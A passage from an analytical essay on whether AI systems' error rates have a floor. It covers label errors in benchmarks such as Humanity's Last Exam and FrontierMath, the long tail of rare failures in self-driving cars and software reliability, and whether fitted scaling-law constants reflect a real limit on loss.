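Here θ is the system's true accuracy, and r is the share of its answers that the checkers mark as correct. The checkers accept a right answer with probability s and a wrong one with probability α. Suppose s is 97% and α is 2%. A system with a true error rate of 1% will have a measured error rate of about 4%. If its developers cut the true rate tenfold, to 0.1%, the measured rate falls only to 3.1%, so a chart of it may look nearly flat.

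Solving the formula for θ requires a very good estimate of s, the checkers' own reliability. If the measured score is 96.5%, the system is perfect if s is 96.5% and wrong about 1% of the time if s is 97.5%.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) was the first to document wrong labels at scale. It examined ten standard test sets, most of them collections of images, and found that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. Larger models did better than smaller ones on the mislabelled items when scored against the original labels but worse when scored against the corrected ones, apparently because they had learned to reproduce the labellers' mistakes. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites the 3.3% figure alongside its own audit, which removed 5.3% of 69,168 test items. The share removed ranged from 0.6% in one benchmark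 to 18.2% in another.

Errors are much more common in some of the hardest recent tests. *HLE-Verified* (2026) covers the 2,500 very difficult academic questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Only 668 passed review unchanged. The reviewers revised another 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average after the revision, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the problem or the answer had been wrong.

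FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, shows how errors in an answer key can be mistaken for a limit on the models. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), GPT-5 attempted the problems 32 times. Going from one attempt to two added 5.4 points to the share it had solved at least once, but going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. It then made 100 more attempts at each of ten problems it had never solved, and solved none of them. Epoch pooled the results of every model it had run and estimated that the share solved would level off below 70%. It allowed for faults in at most 10% of the problems and concluded that about 20% were probably beyond the models available then.

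Epoch AI later checked the problems and in June 2026 corrected or removed 128 of the 300 in the tiers the estimate had covered, according to the change log of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Repeated attempts will match a wrong answer key only by accident, so errors in the key probably caused some of the apparent limit on the models' performance. They may not explain all of it, since a model can also fail a sound problem a hundred times.

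Faulty tests can also make a system look better than it is. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, are broken. In one, the instructions show a single leading space where the hidden test requires two, so a program that follows the instructions fails. If all the broken tasks were like that, no model could legitimately score much above 70%, yet the best pass rate had reached 80.3%. One reason is that some tests accept incomplete work. Engineers who reviewed the tasks judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

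Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) made the most careful recount of the errors that remain after benchmarks are cleaned, in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*. They sampled questions from 15 older benchmarks. Developers had largely stopped reporting progress on these because they assumed the remaining errors were mostly bad labels. The researchers gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question where at least one model's answer didn't match the label. They corrected wrong labels and removed contradictory or ambiguous questions. The table gives the average error rates of the models they tested, calculated from their error counts.

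| Benchmark | Task | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | Simple arithmetic stories | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| HotpotQA | Reading comprehension | 22.5% | 6.0% |
| Winograd WSC | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 8.3% | 7.7% |

On most of the benchmarks, more than half the apparent errors came from flaws in the benchmark itself. With the bad questions removed, Vendrow and colleagues could see real failures that followed a pattern. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked how many six-seat buses would carry 4,422 pupils, correctly divided to get 737 and then rounded up to 738. It made this mistake in about 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Three other models, asked which of two events happened second, named the first one more than 85% of the time. Developers who had dismissed the last 5% as label noise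 had no reason to look for such faults, so their belief in a false floor helped errors persist that might have been fixed.

The best of these January 2025 models, OpenAI's o1, already made no errors on ten of the 14 text benchmarks. For clear questions of this kind, there is little sign of an error floor above zero.

### Where experts disagree

Cleaning works best when a careful person can establish the right answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a statistical method for finding suspect labels, and 81% of the items it flagged were mislabelled or subjective. The mislabelled items could be given better labels, but some of the subjective ones had no single defensible answer.

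Disagreement alone doesn't prove that a question is ambiguous. In *MIRROR* (2026), five people independently judged 600 test items and were unanimous on 85.5% of them. Some of the other 87 items may be ambiguous, but people also misread things and get tired. When doctors disagree about a scan, a biopsy may provide the answer.

Suppose, though, that 80% of experts would answer yes to a question and 20% no, and that nothing further would change their minds. The best possible system is wrong 20% of the time if the label comes from one expert chosen at random, but it can be right every time if the label comes from the majority of a large panel. The floor disappears even though nobody has learned anything new about the case. A system that always sides with the majority would also agree with a random expert 80% of the time, while two random experts would agree with each other only 68% of the time,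 so scores "above human agreement" on such questions are not very impressive.

Benchmark builders often deal with disputed questions by removing them. Vendrow and colleagues discarded 352 of 600 questions about pictures, including one that asked whether a baby wore socks when the picture gave no way to tell. That makes sense for a test on which every error should be the model's fault. But users will still ask such questions, and a system with a perfect score on the cleaned test may answer them with a confident guess.

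## The view that failures grow rarer but never run out

Error can persist even when the inputs are adequate, the labels are right and every failure has a fixable cause. On this view, the remaining failure modes, known as the long tail, are so numerous and individually so rare that the correction loop never gets through them all.

### Equal work for every nine

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described working through such a tail in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He called it a "march of nines", in which "every single nine is the same amount of work". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. Karpathy recalled that the problem had looked nearly solved in about 2014, when a Waymo car gave him a perfect drive around Palo Alto. He said that about five years at Tesla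 then yielded two or three nines, with more still to go.

If Karpathy is right, the same amount of work prevents fewer and fewer failures. Raising the success rate from 90% to 99% prevents nine failures in every hundred cases, while raising it from 99.9% to 99.99% takes as much work and prevents nine in every ten thousand.

Driving software needs many nines of reliability because people are good at driving. The Technium's essay *The March of Nines* puts human drivers at roughly one injury collision per million miles and one death per 100 million miles, or eight nines per mile for fatal crashes. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, which is a guess, that is one fatal mistake in ten billion decisions. A program that made one serious mistake in 30,000 decisions would score very well on most machine learning tests, but at the same rate of decisions it would make a serious mistake every 300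 miles on the road. This comparison overstates the gap because most serious driving mistakes kill nobody, though people would have to make a great many harmless ones for each fatal one to close it.

Patel objected that much of the decade spent on self-driving cars went into basic perception and common sense, which newer models get from their general training. Putting such a model to a new use might then be more like taking a working self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy accepted that today's models generalise better but doubted that they do so well enough to skip the long work of making failures rarer.

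The Technium gives two versions of the rule, in which each nine takes either as much work as the last or ten times as much. If the first nine takes one unit of work, five nines take a total of five units under the first version and 11,111 under the second. Both versions are engineers' folklore rather than measurements, but simple mathematics shows when each would hold.

### How quickly the remaining failures decline

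Suppose a system has many failure modes, and mode i occurs on average r_i times per unit of exposure, such as a thousand miles of driving. Developers fix each mode perfectly the first time they see it. If failures occur at random, the chance that mode i has not yet appeared after exposure T is exp(−r_i·T). A mode that has not appeared still contributes its full rate, and one that has appeared contributes nothing. The expected failure rate that remains is therefore

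R(T) = sum over all modes of r_i · exp(−r_i·T)

This is the missing mass from the birdwatcher's problem, with failure modes in place of species.

How fast R(T) falls depends on how the rates vary. Suppose they fall with rank as

r_i = c · i^(−a)

where a is above 1, so that they add up to a finite total. After exposure T, developers have seen most of the modes with rates above 1/T, which are roughly the first (cT)^(1/a) on the list. Adding up the rates of the rest gives

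R(T) ∝ T^(−(1 − 1/a))

Suppose a car's failure modes have rates of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on per thousand miles, so that a = 2. At first the car fails about 1.6 times per thousand miles. After 100,000 miles of driving and fixing, developers have fixed about 17 modes, and the car fails about once in 11,000 miles. After 10 million miles they have fixed about 177, and it fails about once in 113,000 miles. After a billion miles they have fixed about 1,770, and it fails about once in 1.1 million miles. Each tenfold drop in the failure rate takes 100 times as much driving and ten times as many fixes. The rate approaches zero but never reaches it.

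Other patterns give very different costs. The table compares each nine with the one before it.

| How often the failure modes occur | Exposure needed | Fixes needed |
|---|---|---|
| All equally often | The same | One tenth as many |
| Rates fall extremely steeply (very large a) | 10 times as much | About the same number |
| a = 3 | 32 times as much | 3 times as many |
| a = 2 | 100 times as much | 10 times as many |
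| a = 1.5 | 1,000 times as much | 100 times as many |

"Constant work per nine" is therefore true only in special cases. If work means exposure, all the failure modes must be equally common. If work means the number of fixes, the failure rates must fall very steeply, and even then developers need ten times the exposure to find the next batch. The Technium's tenfold rule matches the number of fixes when a = 2.

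Karpathy may have meant that each nine takes the same amount of time, which is possible if the fleet keeps growing. If the total distance driven doubles every year, it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 years, enough for one more nine with a = 2, whether that is the third or the sixth. But gaining two or three nines in five years would be faster than this growth allows, since they need between 10,000 and a million times the exposure. Either Tesla's tail was steeper, or its engineers found ways to remove many failure modes at once.

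The same exponent appears in a theory of how models learn. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) treats a task as a long list of patterns whose frequencies fall with rank as k^(−α). In this theory, a model learns a pattern once the pattern has appeared in the training data. The chance that a pattern with frequency p is missing from D examples is (1 − p)^D, which is close to exp(−p·D) when p is small, so the sum is the same as before. The part of the loss that more data can remove falls as D^(−(α − 1)/α). Requiring several appearances instead of one changes the constant but not the exponent.

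Zou and colleagues also keep a separate irreducible loss, E, so in their theory a task can have both a floor and a long tail. They assume power-law frequencies partly because exponentially falling frequencies would not match how models are known to improve. The theory's agreement with observed scaling laws is therefore weak evidence that real tasks have this kind of tail.

### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

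Software engineers encountered the long tail of rare failures well before machine learning researchers did. In a 1984 study of faults in IBM's software, Edward Adams of IBM found that about a third caused an error only about once in every 5,000 years of running time, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A customer with one computer would almost certainly never see a particular fault of this kind, but it would cause about two errors a year across 10,000 computers.

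Studies like this are uncommon because most fault records don't include how much people used the software. Jones (2020) says in *What do we know about software reliability?* that IBM had this information because it charged customers for machine use. Adams found that most of the benefit of installing fixes preventively came from fixing a few frequent faults that users found early. A fix can also introduce a new error, so a customer may be better off leaving alone a fault that would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use.

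Littlewood and Strigini report the same diminishing returns for a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of testing time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Almost twelve times as much testing had improved reliability less than fourfold. This is close to the square-root law for a = 2, and at that rate a tenfold improvement, or one more nine, would take about 80 times as much testing. The figures come from only one program and depend on a statistical model, but Littlewood and Strigini say they have consistently seen diminishing returns.

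There is also a limit on how bad the tail can be if the number of faults is finite. In 1996 Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, started from the same expression, r·exp(−r·t), for the expected contribution of one fault after time t. A very frequent fault contributes little because someone has probably fixed it, and a very rare one contributes little because it hardly ever occurs. The worst case is a fault with r = 1/t, which contributes 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.718. For N faults, then,

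failure rate ≤ N / (e·t)

A program that started with 100 faults and has run for 10,000 hours should fail no more than about once in 272 hours on average. Calculating this limit requires knowing how many faults there were at the start, but not how often each one causes a failure. The upper bound on the failure rate falls tenfold each time the running time increases tenfold.

Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with several sets of real failure data. In an experiment with 31 known faults, most of the observed times between failures were longer than the average the bound guaranteed. The one that fell far short came from a fault that an earlier correction had introduced. A telephone exchange system sometimes did more than ten times better than the bound, but it got worse again after extensive use, apparently because new installations used the software in new ways. The theory assumes stable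 conditions of use, so the bound may not hold when a system is moved to a new city or a new group of users.

It also matters whether the number of faults, N, is finite. Bishop and Bloomfield consider an extreme case in which a program has infinitely many faults, each infinitely rare. However many faults the developers fix, the failure rate stays the same. Each fault is fixable, but for the developers the result is the same as an error floor. A program of fixed length can't have infinitely many faults. Whether a car or a chatbot can is less clear, because the world keeps producing situations that did not exist when developers built the system.

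Long-range forecasts also depend on the shape of the tail. Adams used a power law, but a later analysis by Mullen found that a log-normal distribution fitted the IBM data better, as Bishop and Bloomfield report in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*. In a log-normal distribution, the natural logarithms of the failure rates follow a bell curve. The standard deviation of that curve was between 2.6 and 3.5 for five IBM products. If it is 3, a fault one standard deviation above the mean causes failures about 400 times as often as a fault one standard deviation below.

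The log-normal is more optimistic than the power law in the long run. Once developers have found more than about half the faults, each further nine of reliability takes less than ten times the exposure, whereas under a power law that multiple never falls. The two curves may be hard to tell apart over the range that most projects can observe.

Some engineers expect the failure rate to level off above zero. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, describes a model in which early failures decline exponentially, leaving a constant failure rate for a long period. That model would suit a machine whose parts break at random. But a constant rate could also mean that the next failure modes are too rare to have appeared yet.

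### Fixing whole groups of failures

These calculations assume that each fix removes one failure mode, but a good fix might remove a hundred. In *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA argue that developers should aim for such fixes. They contrast "reactive" correction loops, in which developers repair the specific error they observed, with "proactive" ones, in which developers identify the general requirement the system failed to meet and then try to fix every failure to meet it.

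Chang and colleagues' main example starts with a fatal crash in 2023, when a Tesla hit a parked fire truck that had its lights on. They infer that Tesla fixed this problem, because they know of no later reports of such crashes. They say the same system then failed around a stopped school bus in 2025, and that both failures happened because it could not respond properly to public service vehicles stopped in traffic with people nearby. US guidance for automated vehicles and California's driver's handbook both cover such situations, so they think a developer who had started from those requirements could have prevented the second failure.

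The example illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it. The paper calls the 2025 event a "potentially fatal crash", but the headline of the news story it cites is about a Tesla knocking down "kid-sized dummies". The 2023 story is about Autopilot, while the 2025 story is about FSD, a different Tesla product. The lack of reported fire truck crashes also doesn't show that anyone fixed the problem, since such crashes are rare anyway.

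In the mathematical model, a system starts with M scenarios it cannot handle, divided equally into K groups. In each round, one of the M scenarios comes up at random. If the system still fails on it, the developers attempt a repair. A reactive repair fixes that scenario with probability p_R, while a proactive repair fixes its whole group with probability p_P. Chang and colleagues assume p_P is lower than p_R because fixing a whole group is harder.

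The expected time to fix everything follows from the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets someone must buy to get every card in a set. When s scenarios remain, the chance of fixing one in the next round is p_R·s/M, so the expected wait is M/(p_R·s) rounds. Adding the waits from s = M down to s = 1 gives

reactive rounds = (M/p_R) · H_M

where H_M = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/M, which is roughly ln M + 0.58. The same argument applied to groups gives

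proactive rounds = (K/p_P) · H_K

Suppose there are 10,000 scenarios in 100 groups, and a reactive repair works 90% of the time and a proactive one 45%. The reactive loop takes about 109,000 rounds to fix them all, and the proactive loop takes about 1,150. More than half of the reactive rounds, about 57,600, go to fixing the last 100 scenarios, while the first 5,000 take about 7,700.

Failed repairs also create a backlog. If a repair fails, the developers move on to the next problem and leave the scenario until it comes up again. The expected reactive backlog after t rounds is

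M · [(1 − p_R/M)^t − (1 − 1/M)^t]

The reactive backlog grows while developers discover problems faster than they fix them, then shrinks. The proactive backlog follows a similar formula. In this example it is larger than the reactive backlog for nearly 400 rounds, because group repairs fail more often, and smaller after that. Chang and colleagues point out that people must track each unresolved problem, reconsider its priority and test it again with every release, so a backlog adds work beyond fixing the problems on it.

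The next table adds two cases in which the groups are much less useful. All the figures come from their formulas with M = 10,000.

| Type of repair | Success rate | Rounds to finish | Largest expected backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scenario at a time | 90% | 109,000 | 390 |
| 100 groups of 100 | 45% | 1,150 | 45 |
| 5,000 groups of 2 | 45% | 101,000 | 1,740 |
| 10,000 groups of 1 | 45% | 218,000 | 2,860 |

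With groups of two, the proactive loop still finishes slightly sooner than the reactive loop, but its backlog is over four times as large. With groups of one, it finishes later and has a larger backlog. Chang and colleagues write that even in this worst case the proactive backlog is no larger than the reactive one. That is wrong by their own formula, because they assume that proactive repairs succeed less often than reactive ones.

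### How much the result depends on its assumptions

The hundredfold advantage relies on the model's strong assumption that a successful repair fixes every scenario in its group and that p_P stays the same however large the groups are. With 100 groups, the proactive loop would finish first even if only one repair in 200 worked. In practice, a repair that makes a car stop for fire trucks, ambulances and school buses may still leave it mishandling a tow truck.

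The groups also have to cover every scenario to keep the full hundredfold advantage. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 scenarios, or 1%, do not belong to any group that the developers know about. The developers must find and fix those one at a time, which takes about 57,600 rounds at a 90% success rate, so most of the advantage disappears. Fixing the groups would still bring the failure rate down to 1% of its starting value in about a thousand rounds, which might be enough for a film recommender but not for a car.

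Chang and colleagues propose to find the groups by using language models to read written requirements, such as safety standards and driving manuals, and extract the conditions that a system must handle. They would place each observed error in the resulting "test space" to look for patterns of weakness. They offer no experiment, and the first of their six open problems is how to find all the relevant conditions. Written requirements contain only what their writers thought of. Karpathy mentions people putting traffic cones on Waymo cars, which a driver's handbook is unlikely to cover.

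The example also makes the unrealistic assumption that all scenarios are equally common, which makes the tail look easier to deal with than it is. Under this assumption, the reactive loop gains a nine every 25,600 rounds, so Karpathy's rule holds exactly. In Adams's data, the frequencies are far from equal. When some scenarios are 400 times as common as others, the last ones take far longer to appear.

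This assumption doesn't generally affect both kinds of loop uniformly, although Chang and colleagues say it does. Unequal frequencies do little harm to the proactive loop if every rare scenario shares a group with a common one, since developers will fix the whole group when the common one appears. If school buses are rare and fire trucks are common, developers who fix both after the first fire truck don't have to wait for a school bus. A group in which every scenario is rare will still take a long time to turn up, and it may contain the most dangerous failures.

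The model also assumes that repairs never break anything that used to work. Engineers know this is false for ordinary software. Littlewood (1996) writes in *Evaluation of Software Dependability* that attempted fixes commonly introduce new faults. In Bishop and Bloomfield's theory, an occasional bad fix does little lasting damage because developers eventually find the new fault, as they would have found the old one. But in a safety-critical system, the new fault could be much worse than the one it replaced.

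If updates keep introducing new faults, however, the correction loop can't bring the failure rate down to zero. Suppose updates add one new failing scenario every 100 rounds on average, each as common as the others in the example. Failures stop declining when developers fix scenarios only as fast as new ones appear. With repairs that work 90% of the time, this happens when about 1.1% of rounds still end in failure. More rounds won't lower that figure, but more careful updates will. Chang and colleagues argue that a proactive loop has an advantage here because it needs fewer rounds of retraining, each of which could break something. But a broad repair may change more of the system's behaviour than a narrow one, which could cancel that advantage.

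In a section on opposing views, their paper concedes that a narrow, well-defined task with good data may not need a proactive loop, and that after a serious failure developers should make a quick, specific fix whatever else they do. Reactive correction may also be enough if developers can list all the possible errors, if the errors have little in common, or if general repairs are far harder than specific ones. Where the goal keeps changing, as with a program that writes jokes meant to go viral, user feedback may be the only useful guide.

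They also allow that a model might find the groups without help. After seeing enough rare combinations, it could learn a broader rule that covers new ones. This resembles Patel's objection to the march of nines, since a model with some common sense might apply a lesson about fire trucks to school buses even if its developers were thinking only of fire trucks. The number of separate lessons, K, would then depend on the model as well as the task, and a better model could have a shorter tail on the same roads.

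## Whether scaling-law fits reveal a real floor

The constant E in a scaling law should show whether a task has a floor, but only if it measures a property of language and is not mostly a by-product of curve fitting.

### From guessing letters to fitting curves

Claude Shannon published the first well-known estimates of the entropy of English in 1951. He had people guess the next letter of a passage until they got it right, and recorded how many guesses each letter took. Someone who always guessed the same way could rebuild the passage from those numbers alone, so the uncertainty in the numbers is an upper bound on the entropy of the text. A related calculation gives a lower bound. With about 100 letters of context, the bounds put the entropy between roughly 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

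Researchers now train dozens or hundreds of models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and record each model's loss on text it has not seen. They then fit the equation L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b to those losses by adjusting E, A, B, a and b, where L is the loss, N is the model's size and D is the amount of training text. The fitted value of E depends on how quickly the curve flattens over the range of models they could train.

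In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a scaling law to more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the floor, E, at 1.69 nats per token. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, repeated the fit for the research institute Epoch AI. They recovered 245 of the runs from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart, and left out five outliers. Their E was 1.82 with a standard error of 0.03, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.76 to 1.88 and excludes the original value. The main cause, which one of the original team's lead authors confirmed, was that the original fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, so it stopped before reaching the best fit.

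A difference of 0.12 nats is large compared with the loss that remains to be removed. For a model with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and about 1.4 trillion training tokens, the original formula implies that unlimited scaling could remove another 0.23 nats, and the refitted one implies 0.16. Almost a third of the reduction implied by the original formula therefore came from a mistake in the fitting.

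The standard error of 0.03 also leaves out any error in E that would come from using the wrong formula. Besiroglu and colleagues obtained it by refitting the same formula to random resamples of the same runs, so it measures only how much E would vary if the formula were right.

### How much the floor depends on the formula

A formula with a floor usually fits better than one without. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) examines six models from Pythia, a family of open language models all trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving the floor term, E, out of the fit nearly halved the exponent for model size and made the mean squared error almost ten times as large.

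The change in the exponent follows from the algebra. When data are fixed and L = E + A/N^a, the slope of the curve on logarithmic axes is

apparent exponent = a · (L − E)/L

If half the loss is removable, a formula without the floor term E will give an exponent half its true size, and so will underestimate how quickly the removable part of the loss shrinks.

This is good evidence that the curve bends, but weaker evidence that it is bending towards a floor, because a curve also bends if its exponent shrinks as models grow. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) drew ten points, with 2% noise, from a constructed curve that has no floor and whose exponent drops from 0.47 to 0.33 partway along. They then fitted a formula with a floor, L = E + A/C^a, where C is compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Two fits differed in quality by less than 0.12%, but their estimates of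 the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 75.

Mlodozeniec and Frei also calculated a band that is guaranteed to contain the prediction of every fit within 1% of the best. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the band extends from a loss of 0.12 to 0.24, but the curve that generated the data gives about 0.045. All the good fits predicted too high a loss because the formula could only match the bend by adding a floor that did not exist. Mlodozeniec and Frei designed the curve to be ambiguous, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens with real models. But it shows that all the good fits to a dataset can have a similar floor even when the true curve has none.

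They also examined four published sets of training runs, including Chinchilla's and those for Meta's Llama 3. For each set, they searched for fits that matched the data at least as well as the one the usual procedure returns. At 300 times the largest training compute, the fits' predictions of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. A higher floor with a steeper fall in loss looks much like a lower floor with a gentler fall until the models get very large.

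Some of this spread comes from poor searching rather than a lack of data. The standard procedure's results were 2% to 180% worse than the best possible by the usual measure of fit, so a better search would rule out some of the alternatives.

Forecasters nevertheless often treat E as settled. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared models that read images with and without a separate image-processing component. The design without one needed more compute throughout the range they measured. They predict that it will catch up at 6.1 × 10^21 arithmetic operations, with an 80% interval from 4.2 × 10^21 to 10^22. That interval assumes that the fitted laws continue to hold and that E depends only on the data. It spans a factor of 2.4, which is probably too narrow given how much near-equal fits can disagree.

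### Two formulas for code

The choice of formula can greatly change the estimated floor. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on computer code and fitted two formulas to the results. The Chinchilla formula gave a floor of 0.2193, while the Farseer formula, which lets the benefit of extra data depend on model size, gave a floor of about 0.0000008.

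Luo and colleagues then trained three more models with greater compute to see which formula predicted better. The last row of the table shows predictions calculated from their formulas for a model they did not train.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Measured loss | Farseer prediction | Chinchilla prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.257 | 0.259 | 0.266 |
| 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.254 | 0.253 | 0.262 |
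| 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.259 | 0.256 | 0.263 |
| 10 billion | 5 trillion | | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Farseer predicted the loss more accurately than the Chinchilla formula in all three tests. The Chinchilla formula's predictions were too high each time, as they would be if its floor were too high.

Farseer's own limit is no more believable, though. As the number of parameters grows, the fitted exponent for data shrinks to zero, and the loss approaches 0.0000008 regardless of the amount of data. Taken literally, this means that a large enough model trained on one page of code could predict all other code almost perfectly. E is defined at infinity, where a formula can give absurd results even if it is accurate over the range where researchers fitted it.

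Luo and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that the floor is near zero. A passage of 4,095 tokens will almost never appear twice in a training set, so the token that follows it there is certain. This is true of the training set, but it describes memorisation. In new code, the fact that nobody has written the preceding 4,095 tokens before doesn't determine what comes next. Luo and colleagues measured their losses on private code that the models had not seen, so the relevant floor is the uncertainty in new code.

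Barkeshli and colleagues would not use the Chinchilla formula to predict loss. On the Chinchilla data, a small neural network trained to predict loss from model size and amount of data had roughly half the formula's error on held-out runs. The network has no constant that anyone could read as a floor. Fitting a separate curve for each model size also worked much better than a single formula, and the exponent for data then varied between about 0.3 and 0.6.

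### How the floor depends on tokens, text and context

Even a perfect fit would give the floor only for a particular tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens), kind of text and amount of context. E is normally a loss per token, so it depends on how long the tokens are. If tokens average four characters, 1.82 nats per token is about 0.66 bits per character, near the bottom of Shannon's range. If they average three, the same loss is about 0.87 bits per character. Measuring loss per byte of text avoids this problem. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues do this and estimate a floor of 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334.

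The fitted floor depends on how predictable the text is. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small models on real web pages and on deliberately simplified language. The simplest text came from a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before it, and its fitted floor was 5.40 nats per token. The floor was 4.04 for text from a one-layer neural network, 3.81 for text from a two-layer one, and 3.18 for the web pages. Real language has the lowest floor because its earlier words make later ones easier to predict.

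A model can only use this information if its context extends far enough back. The floor of 3.18 was for models with a 50-token context. Barkeshli and colleagues got 2.80 in another experiment with a 100-token context, although they had changed other settings too.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, measured how uncertainty about the next token (its entropy) falls as context grows. They used the losses of well-trained models as upper bounds on the entropy, because the number of possible passages grows exponentially with length and they could not count what follows each one. For simple children's stories, the entropy fell in proportion to the context length raised to the power −0.325, so doubling the context cut it by about 20%. For Wikipedia articles, the exponent was −0.265, and doubling the context cut the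 entropy by about 17%.

Their theory explains why more training data helps models to use longer contexts. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). With P training tokens, random noise in the measured link is about P^(−1/2). A model can't learn to use links weaker than the noise, so its useful context grows as P^(1/(2β)). If entropy falls with context as n^(−γ), the removable loss should then fall as

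P^(−γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues measured β as 0.88 for the stories and 0.94 for Wikipedia, which gives predicted exponents of 0.185 and 0.141. Both predictions agreed well with the learning curves of models they trained, even though they had not used those curves to choose γ or β.

If this is right, some of the apparent floor comes from information that the model cannot yet access or use. But the theory still allows entropy to approach a positive limit. The estimates of γ come from fitting a power law with no constant, and the Pythia example shows how much that choice can change an exponent. The experiments also covered useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens, so they provide little evidence about models that process whole books.

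The electrical engineer Wolfgang Hilberg had a similar idea much earlier. Around 1990 he reinterpreted Shannon's results and proposed that the entropy of a text of t words has two parts, one that grows in proportion to t and another that grows more slowly:

H(t) = h·t + A·t^β, with β between 0 and 1

Dębowski (2025) gives this version in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*. This β is unrelated to the previous one. Dividing by t gives the entropy per word, which falls towards h, the floor for unlimited context. Hilberg's rough estimate of β was 0.5, from passages of no more than about 100 characters. More recent estimates, made with data compression programs on much larger collections of text, are about 0.8 in a variety of languages. With β at 0.8, the part above the floor shrinks as t^(−0.2), so halving it takes 32 times as much text, and such a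 slow decline is very hard to distinguish from a floor.

### Why a floor on loss is not a floor on mistakes

Dębowski describes an imaginary kind of text, the Santa Fe process, that has both a floor and a long tail. Each statement in it gives the number of a fact and says whether that fact is true. The writer picks the facts at random, some far more often than others. A coin flip decides at the start whether each fact is true, and this never changes. A reader can predict whether a fact is true only after it has come up once.

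New facts keep appearing, but more and more rarely, so the loss above the floor shrinks as a power law. The floor comes entirely from uncertainty about which fact the writer will mention next. A model that reached the floor would never get a fact wrong, though its loss would still be substantial.

Real text also contains false statements and questions with no known answer, so its floor is not so harmless. But much of that floor must come from choices between equally good wordings, like the variable names in Majumdar's example. Even if we knew E exactly, we would not know what part of it corresponds to errors that anyone cares about.

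Two models with nearly the same loss can also differ greatly in skill. Suppose one token in every thousand determines whether an answer is right, and two models predict the rest equally well. One gives the right token a probability of 90% and the other 10%. If they choose tokens according to those probabilities, the first gets 10% of the answers wrong and the second 90%. Yet their average losses differ by only 0.0022 nats per token, less than a tenth of the standard error in Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of E. A model whose loss is very close to the floor could therefore still make many correctable mistakes.

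Averages also hide differences between subjects. Chen and colleagues fitted separate curves for different kinds of images and found that the simpler design was close to catching up on science and mathematics but far behind on photo captions.

### What would settle the question

Researchers can test whether a fitted floor is real by training models on data whose entropy is already known. Barkeshli and colleagues used random walks through a network, in which each step goes to one of the current point's neighbours with equal probability. Their main network had 8,192 points with an average of 13 neighbours each. If every point had exactly 13 neighbours, the floor would be ln 13 (about 2.56 nats per step), and researchers could check whether the usual fits recover that value using results from small models only.

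These walks produce scaling laws even though neither the walks nor the network contains any power laws, so power laws in language can't be the only cause of scaling laws. But a random walk has no long-range structure, since each step depends only on the current point. A method that finds the right floor for random walks could still fail on English, where much of the difficulty comes from slow gains over long contexts. A deeper problem, which Barkeshli and colleagues point out, is that the entropy of English has no intrinsic definition, because no true random process generates the language. We can still define a floor by choosing which population of writers and which context to measure.

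Another approach is to replace the single best estimate of E with a guaranteed range. Mlodozeniec and Frei's algorithm divides the possible values of the constants into boxes and calculates the best fit that any point in each box could achieve. It discards boxes that cannot contain a good fit and splits the rest into smaller ones. For formulas with three constants, it can certify the range of predictions in minutes. For the usual five, the necessary precision required more computing than they had available, so they give no certified range for E on any of the four published datasets. Such a range would also depend on the formula, and we could not use it to determine whether the floor for code is closer to 0.22 or to zero.

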